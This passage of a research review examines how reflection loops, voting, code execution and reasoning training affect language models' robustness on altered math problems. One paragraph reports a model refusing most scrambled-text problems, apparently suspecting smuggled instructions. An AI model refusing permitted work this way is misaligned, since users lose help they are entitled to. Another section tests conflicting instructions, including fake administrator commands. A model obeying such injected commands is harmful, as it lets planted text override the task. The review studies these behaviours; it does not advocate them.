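| All altered problems | 62.9 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 69.5 |

Compositional prompting raised accuracy by 2.5 points on the original problems and 2.6 on the altered ones, so the gap between them hardly changed (from 11.25 points to 11.15). Even this small reduction overstates the effect on robustness, because 16 of the 25 additional altered problems the model solved had missing information, and the prompt included instructions for responding to those. Without that category, the gap grew from 8.1 points to 9.5. That increase could be due to chance, since the model solved only three more of the original problems.

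The step-by-step checks did not help on problems with irrelevant details. GPT-3.5 solved 75 of 120 with the checks and 76 with CoT, although the prompt included a warning about distractions.

The results for CoT with voting suggest why. Voting raised accuracy on the originals and on six kinds of alteration, but not on irrelevant details or missing information, the two kinds where the model has to judge what the problem provides. Slips usually lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer can win even with fewer than half the votes. But a misreading tends to produce the same wrong answer each time. If a model misreads a problem 70% of the time and always gets 185 when it does, a single answer is right 30% of the time, but a vote among five is right only 16% of the time.

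Compositional prompting with voting solved 85 of the problems with irrelevant details, 11 more than CoT with voting. Li and colleagues credit repeated attempts, but CoT with voting also used them and gained nothing. Perhaps voting on each step helps because a wrong subtraction is then kept only if it wins the vote on that step. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, though, so a larger test is needed to confirm it.

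### Repeated code runs on GSM-Symbolic

Running code removes arithmetic errors, and it closed phi-2's gap on GSM-Symbolic in the experiment by Długosz and colleagues, but the model still has to choose which numbers to use. In one GSM-PLUS problem, Jack has $100 and Sophia gives him a fifth of her $100, then spends $30 of the rest on a book. Jack ends up with $120, but MAmmoTH-13B, a model trained to solve problems with programs, wrote one that calculated 100 − 1/5 − 30 and got $69.80.

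In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested whether running code repeatedly makes a model more robust than reasoning in words. He ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 on the original and altered versions of 1,000 problems sampled from the main version of GSM-Symbolic. The model reasoned in words, wrote a single program, or wrote code one step at a time for up to 15 turns and received each result before continuing.

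| Method | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Drop (points) | Only original right | Only altered right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (CoT) | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| Single code run | 97.2 | 95.5 | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Repeated code runs | 96.4 | 95.0 | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

Repeated code runs didn't make the model more robust. Reasoning in words gave the highest accuracy on both sets and the smallest drop between them, but that drop was smaller than the one for repeated runs by only one problem in 1,000. Kutakh also compared how often problems went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right or stayed the same, and found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.096).

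The evidence is weaker than 1,000 pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only 100 templates. One template had a large effect. In it, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The wording is ambiguous, since he could be buying 40 fewer than the 60 cannolis he buys or 40 fewer than the 100 he then has. Both code methods failed on nine of 11 altered versions of this problem, while reasoning in words failed on two. Without this template, the number of problems solved only in the original would fall to about 16 for words, 22 for single runs and 16 for repeated runs.

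Another template shows a model keeping a misreading through several steps. Mike has three pen pals, who each send him two five-page letters a week. He answers each letter with one of the same length and takes six minutes a page, so he writes for 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or three hours. With repeated code runs, Haiku gave six hours as the answer on all eight copies of the original, apparently because it counted the letters he receives as well as those he writes. Kutakh concludes that iteration can't fix a problem that the model has set up wrongly.

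That conclusion is too general for this experiment. If a piece of code failed, the model was instructed to correct the current step and "DO NOT restart solving from Step 1". It was never instructed to reconsider its reading of the problem, as it could be with a reflection prompt. The results do show that feedback from running code is little help here, because code based on a misreading usually runs without an error.

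A third template may have a faulty answer key. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long and flowers that grow 12 inches wide, and she leaves 1.5 feet between plants. She owns 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. The key gives $342, which is (111 / 1.5 − 17) × 6 and ignores the width of the flowers. All three methods gave about $162. If the gap is measured between the edges of neighboring flowers, exactly 45 flowers fit and Pat spends $168, which is much closer to the models' answer than to the key's. Kutakh treats the models' answer as a failure of understanding, but also suggests testing such problems on people. With this key, a reflection loop would reject a nearly correct answer and keep prompting the model for another.

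The experiment tested only one model on the main version of GSM-Symbolic, whose problems contain no deliberately irrelevant details. The model may also have seen GSM-Symbolic during training, which could favour reasoning in words.

### Prompts that name the likely mistake

If a model repeats a misreading when asked for a general review, the prompt could instead name the mistake to look for. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) tried a simple version of this by telling models, before their first answer, to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". The same instruction would be easy to add to a critique prompt.

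Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, tested prompts of this kind on 200 proof problems, from middle school to undergraduate level. They first classified the models' errors, then wrote prompts aimed at the common ones. One prompt asked the model to check its logic step by step after answering. Another asked it to reason rigorously and prove any advanced theorem it used, and a third combined both instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs. The table shows how many each model got right.

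| Model | Plain | Check the logic | Be rigorous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 49 | 48 | 56 | 58 |
| o4-mini | 42 | 49 | 41 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 74 | 72 | 65 | 75 |

No prompt helped all three models by a useful amount. The totals also hide larger gains and losses at individual education levels. With the combined prompt, DeepSeek-R1 solved four more middle-school problems and six more undergraduate ones, but nine fewer high-school ones. Each model attempted each problem only once, so some of these differences are noise.

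Guo and colleagues also calculated a "best" score from the most successful prompt at each level. DeepSeek-R1's is 84 correct proofs. That number is too optimistic, because picking the highest of four noisy scores would raise the total even if the prompts had no effect. All three models are reasoning models and none went through several rounds, so the results are only indirect evidence about reflection loops with general-purpose models.

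Models make much better use of feedback about their particular answer. In *RefineBench* (2025), Llama 3.1-70B met all the requirements on 4.7% of tasks at first and on 4.6% after repeatedly refining its own work. With guidance, it reached 69.7%. It also improved greatly when it refined its own work with the full grading checklist in the prompt. In *DecompGym* (2026), which tests the design of optimization algorithms, reflecting on a judge's feedback repaired 94 of 119 failures on the next try, while a fresh attempt repaired 67. Reflection helped most when the feedback identified the defect.

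An outside judge or a checklist gives a model much of the help that an answer key does, so these gains don't show that a model could find the defect on its own. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) is more encouraging. It found that reasoning models' own checks after answering rarely led to real changes, but that prompting them to reflect more fully corrected 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had failed. Any new attempt might have corrected some of those cases, so the effect of the fuller reflection itself is probably smaller.

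### The nearest tests with distracting text

No published experiment seems to have tested several rounds of reflection on mathematics problems with irrelevant details. The MAPS experiment left out GSM-NoOp.

The closest experiment is in Zhou's *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026). Qwen3-8B answered HotPotQA questions, each with two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight distracting ones. When its answer didn't match the answer key, the model reflected and tried again, for up to five attempts. Zhou compared free-text reflections with a fixed format that required the model to assign its error to one of five types. One type was looking at the wrong paragraph, the error that distracting text should cause.

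The model solved 50 of 100 difficult questions with free text and 38 with the fixed format, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.059). In the fixed format, 96 of the 100 first diagnoses attributed the error to the formatting of the answer. In one case, the model gave that diagnosis twice before it identified the real error, using the wrong paragraph, and then answered correctly. So offering the right diagnosis as an option isn't enough to make a model select it. The experiment didn't include the same questions without distracting paragraphs, so it can't show whether reflection closes the gap in accuracy between the two versions.

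Another approach is to have the model judge every number before it calculates anything. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*, added irrelevant details to Bangla versions of two sets of school mathematics problems. They had models write each solution as a graph that marks every quantity as relevant or irrelevant, which a program then executes. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, without any extra training:

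| Problem set | Prompt | Original (%) | With irrelevant details (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVAMP | CoT | 72.3 | 48.7 | 23.6 |
| MSVAMP | Graph | 74.2 | 61.1 | 13.1 |
| MGSM | CoT | 76.8 | 54.3 | 22.5 |
| MGSM | Graph | 60.4 | 47.7 | 12.7 |

On MSVAMP, the graph nearly halved the gap and raised both scores, which reflection has not yet been shown to do. On MGSM, the gap narrowed only because accuracy fell more on the original problems than on the altered ones. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma did worse with the graph on three of the four scores, so the format may be hard for small models. After Al Nazi and colleagues trained the 12B model to write these graphs, it beat its CoT scores on all four sets, although the training problems had no added irrelevant details.

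### Which mistakes a recheck can fix

Arithmetic errors are the easiest mistakes to fix, because a second calculation is unlikely to go wrong in the same way. When a model misreads the question, rechecking the answer, voting across several attempts and running code can all fail to correct the mistake, and they probably will unless something makes the model read the question differently.

A useful review prompt would therefore hide the old answer at first and have the model state what each number describes and whether it changes the quantity in question. People can make this kind of correction too. *TEC* (2026) describes someone who looked up who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes", failed once, noticed a misinterpretation, and succeeded on the second try. A language model without search failed all five times. This is a single case, and the model may not have known the answer.

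Missing knowledge is a separate problem. If a model lacks the theorem required for a proof, or the fact that answers a question, it can't recover it by rereading its own work. Guo and colleagues suggest specialist training data and formal proof checkers, both of which provide outside information. School word problems require little specialist knowledge, so missing knowledge matters less for GSM-Symbolic than for harder mathematics.

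Using an answer key makes these distinctions harder to test. If a program rejects 185 and the prompt demands a different answer, as in MAPS, the model could reach 190 by elimination. Large gains on GSM-NoOp would then be weak evidence that the model had learned to recognize an irrelevant detail. A fairer test would remove the key and check whether the critique identifies the irrelevant statement. It should also include the same problems without that statement, to measure how often the review makes a model discard a number it needs.

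## Models trained to check themselves: what remains of the gap

The best reasoning models now lose little accuracy when someone alters a mathematics problem, provided the new text contains everything needed to solve it. In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, which Golikov and colleagues released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3%, while some open models lost about 50% on the same changes. Losses are still larger when a typing error destroys a number, when a problem has no answer, or when a failed attempt remains in the model's context.

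### Checking inside a single answer

A reflection loop reviews an answer after it is finished, while a reasoning model checks results and goes back over doubtful steps partway through one long answer. A reasoning model's developers use an answer key only during training, but the models with MAPS still had access to an answer key in the comparison with o1-preview and o3-mini.

Checking along the way has two advantages over a reflection loop. The model can catch a bad step before building on it, and it can spend more time on problems that are difficult for it. But the checks can still miss a misreading of the problem, as they can in a loop.

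### Thirteen reversible changes to AIME problems

Golikov and colleagues changed only the text of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. They used 13 changes of four kinds:

| Kind | Changes |
|---|---|
| Words | Put "not not" before numbers and adjectives; swap terms for their opposites; wrap terms in symbols, such as 3(p) for p |
| Mixed problems | Alternate the lines, words or characters of two problems, only one of which the model has to solve |
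| Order | Reverse the sentences, the words, or the characters within each word |
| Grids | Write the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or in a line that snakes across rows or down columns |

A short program can undo every change exactly. The prompt explains the rule (except for "not not", which needs no explanation) and tells the model to restore the original text before solving the problem. Each closed model attempted every problem eight times and each open model 16 times, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer.

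GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, presumably in percentage points. The five open models did much worse. Qwen3-30B-Thinking lost 47% and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53%, and the largest average loss was 54%.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer the vast majority of prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. A refusal doesn't show that Claude would have got the problem wrong, so its 52% isn't comparable with the open models' losses.

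The averages also hide large differences between types of change. All the models coped fairly well with altered words. On AIME 2024, when the text snaked across rows, Gemini solved 99% of the problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When it snaked down columns, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen3 to about 1%. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output solved no problems when the text was written in a zigzag or interleaved character by character with another problem.

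These changes break words into separate characters. A language model reads text in tokens, which usually cover several characters, so a word spread over several lines becomes a very different sequence of tokens. Golikov and colleagues correctly point out that a person with pen and paper could decode all of these texts, but the task still requires very accurate copying. If a model copies each character correctly 99.9% of the time, it will restore a 300-character problem without an error 74% of the time. At 99% per character, that falls to 5%. A small difference in copying accuracy could therefore produce a very large difference in scores, even between models that are equally good at mathematics. Letting the models run code would remove most of this difficulty.

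The open models' failures do show a limit of self-checking, however. Badly decoded text is usually easy to recognize, but a model that can't decode the text gains little from trying the same thing again. On the rectangle problems, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of them. Many of those answers probably hit the token limit, which counts as a failure. Qwen3 wrote only 13,000 tokens on average when the text snaked down columns, so running out of tokens is a less likely explanation for its 1% score. Golikov and colleagues call these long, unproductive answers "cognitive thrashing".

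### Several problems in one context

To study reasoning without the decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several unaltered problems in one prompt. The models had to solve all of them within a limit of 128,000 tokens, but only the last was scored. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem after solving others. The closed models were less affected, although cost limited their test to prompts with one problem or four.

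The proposed explanation is *intra-query attention dilution*. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. While some of the open models were solving the fourth problem, their middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the three earlier problems and solutions. Golikov and colleagues conclude that earlier working left in the context interferes with solving the current problem.

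This is plausible, but the attention figures are weak evidence for it. If the four solutions were equally long and attention were spread evenly, about 86% of it would go to the earlier problems. The models already gave most of that material little attention. The experiment also didn't test whether accuracy recovered when attention to the earlier working was reduced. Accuracy may also have fallen because some answers ran out of tokens, or because models put less effort into the last of several problems.

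The result suggests that working left in the context from earlier rounds of reflection could make later reasoning worse, offsetting part of the benefit of another attempt. Golikov and colleagues didn't test this. The earlier text in their study was about unrelated problems, whereas a failed attempt at the same problem may contain useful steps as well as misleading ones. The effect should also depend on how much of each attempt the loop keeps. The MAPS prompts list old answers without the working, so the effect should be smaller with them than in a loop that passes on whole solutions.

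### Failed attempts at the same problem

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to a reflection loop. They gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two wrong solutions already in the prompt, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from the strongest open models in the experiment, which solved these problems on some attempts but not others.

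The table shows average accuracy, calculated from the published scores, on 60 such problems from AIME and HMMT, another American competition. Each model answered every problem 16 times.

| Model | No earlier attempt (%) | One wrong attempt (%) | Two wrong attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 75.5 | 61.4 | 57.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.1 | 48.8 | 47.0 |
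| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.9 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1 | 17.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 36.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8 | 27.4 | 24.5 |

One wrong attempt lowered the scores of the two closed models by 2 to 3 points and those of most of the open models by 12 to 15. (Gemini 3 Pro's AIME 2025 scores are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in all three conditions, so one set may be a copying error.) Size made a large difference only for GPT-OSS. The smaller Nemotron and Qwen3 models lost about the same share of their accuracy as the larger ones, roughly 20% for Nemotron and 30% for Qwen3.

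This is close to the control that the MAPS experiment lacked. With an answer key, every retry follows a wrong answer, so the choice is whether to show the model that answer or let it start afresh. These open models did clearly better with a fresh start. The match isn't perfect, since the wrong solutions mostly came from other models and the prompt asked for a check rather than a full critique. General-purpose models might also react differently.

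Recognizing a mistake evidently isn't enough to stop it from influencing a model's next attempt. Even when the models were told that the earlier attempt was wrong, their accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests. Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the cases where a model had correctly judged the attempt to be wrong. In those cases, the Nemotron models recovered, and sometimes did better than with no attempt in view, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. In the Game of 24, the models' new solutions resembled the failed ones in structure, as measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

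GPT-OSS-20B also got gradually worse when it refined its own answers over several rounds. Those answers could be right or wrong, as in an ordinary loop without an answer key. Taking the most common of several independent answers steadily improved the same model's results.

In one of two repairs they tried, Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. This raised the model's accuracy when given one wrong attempt from 17.5% to 40.6% on the AIME 2024 problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. Its normal accuracy was about 52% on both sets. The training also made it worse at using correct attempts.

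The other repair was a prompt that had the model plan a strategy without seeing the old attempt, then keep only the steps that seemed correct and useful. On HMMT 2025, this raised Nemotron-32B's score to 92.0%, above the 80.4% it scored when it saw no attempt. GPT-OSS-20B reached 45.8%, up from 20.5% but still below its normal 58.6%. These results support hiding the old answer at the start of a review, though the method needs several extra calls, which could instead be used for a vote. None of the experiments used altered problems, so we don't know whether failed attempts do more harm on them.

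### Irrelevant details in English

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026), Golsefid altered the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. After automatic checks, 4,473 altered problems remained. Four models answered them: the reasoning model o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's small phi4-mini.

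The main measure, *stability*, is accuracy with extra weight on the problems whose text changed most:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m_i$ is the share of the text that changed. The first row below is ordinary accuracy on the originals.

| Alteration | o4-mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) | phi4-mini (%) |
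|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| New wording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant details | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Adding irrelevant details to the problems lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 21 points and o4-mini's by only 1.4. o4-mini's drop is far smaller than the 28.5 points that o1-mini lost on GSM-NoOp in 2024. Some of this improvement may come from clearer questions. Some GSM-NoOp problems were ambiguous, whereas an automatic judge checked that each detail added in the o4-mini test was irrelevant.

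Reasoning training probably helped, but this comparison isn't a controlled test of it. OpenAI's two models differ in more than that training, and phi4-mini wasn't distracted at all, even though it was the weakest model on the original problems. Golsefid classifies Gemini 2.5 Flash as general-purpose, but the model can also reason before answering.

All four models did worse with conflicting instructions, which ranged from mild suggestions of the wrong operation to commands falsely attributed to an administrator. This may not measure reasoning, because a model that obeys a command in its prompt may still have understood the problem.

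### Irrelevant details in Bangla

The results in Bangla are much less encouraging. Al Nazi and colleagues tested two small reasoning models alongside the general-purpose ones, using problems with an average of 2.7 irrelevant details. These details described quantities belonging to other people, other properties of the same objects, or events that were planned and then cancelled.

| Model | Problem set | Original (%) | With irrelevant details (%) | Gap (points) |
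|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MGSM | 82.8 | 62.9 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | MSVAMP | 78.2 | 63.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | MGSM | 88.0 | 70.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MSVAMP | 81.1 | 66.9 | 14.2 |

This is the source of the 14-to-20-point range that *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) repeats in its survey of earlier work. Among the general-purpose models, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost the most, at 40.7 points. Gemma 3 12B, the best of them, lost about 23 points on each set, only about 3 to 9 points more than the reasoning models.

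The irrelevant details also made the reasoning models write nearly twice as much, around 3,500 to 3,800 tokens instead of 1,800 to 2,100. Some answers may have failed because they reached the 7,168-token limit, and a higher limit might reduce the gap.

It is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to the language, but *BanglaMATH* (2025) offers some evidence because it includes a model that Golsefid tested in English. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when textbook problems contained two irrelevant details. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost no accuracy on Golsefid's English problems. The Bangla test had only 60 original problems, from grades 6 to 8, and its added details differed from Golsefid's. Even so, a model that ignores irrelevant details in English may not do so in every language. Results for the small Qwen3 models also shouldn't be taken to represent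 current frontier models, in Bangla or in English.

### Typing errors that destroy information

GPT-5.4 handled scrambled AIME problems almost perfectly, but ordinary typing errors lowered its accuracy more on much easier problems. Zhu and colleagues swapped adjacent characters in 10% of the words in 100 GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell from 97% to 82% with thinking off and from 96% to 73% with thinking on. Replacing characters with their neighbours on the keyboard lowered accuracy by 4 points with thinking off and 9 points with thinking on.

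Zhu and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning increases the damage, but with 100 problems, the difference between 82% and 73% could be chance. The average over all four of their benchmarks is somewhat stronger evidence. Keyboard errors lowered it by 14.7 points with thinking on and 9.3 with it off, so at the very least, thinking didn't help.

Where the errors fall helps explain the contrast with the AIME result. A scrambled AIME problem still contains all its information, and the prompt includes instructions for recovering it. But a typing error can turn $18 into $81, which leaves a sensible problem with a different answer. In the four open models that Zhu and colleagues analysed, swapped characters made 77% of previously correct answers wrong when they changed a number and 33% when they didn't. Checking can't recover a number that is no longer there, so part of this gap isn't a failure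 of reasoning.

### Problems that have no answer

Some altered problems call for a refusal. The models Golsefid tested flagged missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. The three stronger models flagged an impossible premise in only 7% to 8% of cases, compared with 47% for Phi4-mini. The stronger models usually carried on with the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have encouraged this, though it didn't stop the models from pointing out missing information.

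*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on olympiad problems. It used data from a competition that counts a model's correct answer as fragile if any of several kinds of rewriting lowers accuracy by at least 25 points. A premise that contradicted the rest of the problem was the decisive change in 43% of cases, while surface changes such as rewording were decisive in at most 10%. These percentages are rough because only seven problems were suitable for the analysis.

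They also ran two small reasoning models on contradictory versions of problems from the AMC, an easier competition. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B didn't flag the contradiction in any of its 274 answers, and gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B reached its 16,000-token limit in 79% of its answers instead of declining to answer.

Stronger models seem to have become much better at rejecting false premises. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove plausible research-level statements without telling them that the statements are false. According to its instructions for choosing new statements, models have become "incredibly good" at refuting them. The tendency to accept impossible premises in school problems is therefore not a permanent limit of language models, although the habit of refuting false research statements may not carry over to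 questioning homework problems.

### Where frontier and open models stand in late 2026

Frontier models have nearly solved the older tests. GPT-5.4 reached 97% on GSM8K even with thinking off, and some of the problems it missed may be faulty. The newer models that Singh and colleagues tested lost only 2.4 points on average on the main version of GSM-Symbolic. AIME problems are nearly solved too, and scrambling them lowers the best model's score by 3%. These tests can still distinguish between small open models, but they leave almost no gap for reflection to close in frontier models.

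Newer tests that spread the work over several turns find larger losses. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided 620 science and mathematics problems into linked tasks of 3 to 13 turns, then introduced faults such as a false premise, conflicting evidence or a misleading suggestion about method. They tested eight models from four families, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Faults in the reasoning, such as a statement that contradicted an earlier result, lowered task success the most.

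The models often continued without detecting the fault. Sometimes it had no visible effect for several turns, until the model used the affected result. Once an error had spread beyond its original turn, the model was much more likely to keep it than to recover. A reflection loop also passes results from one turn to the next, so it could preserve mistakes in the same way.

Lyu and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy on the unaltered tasks could lose more accuracy when a fault appeared. They interpreted this as a gap between capability and robustness, though the weaker models had less accuracy to lose.
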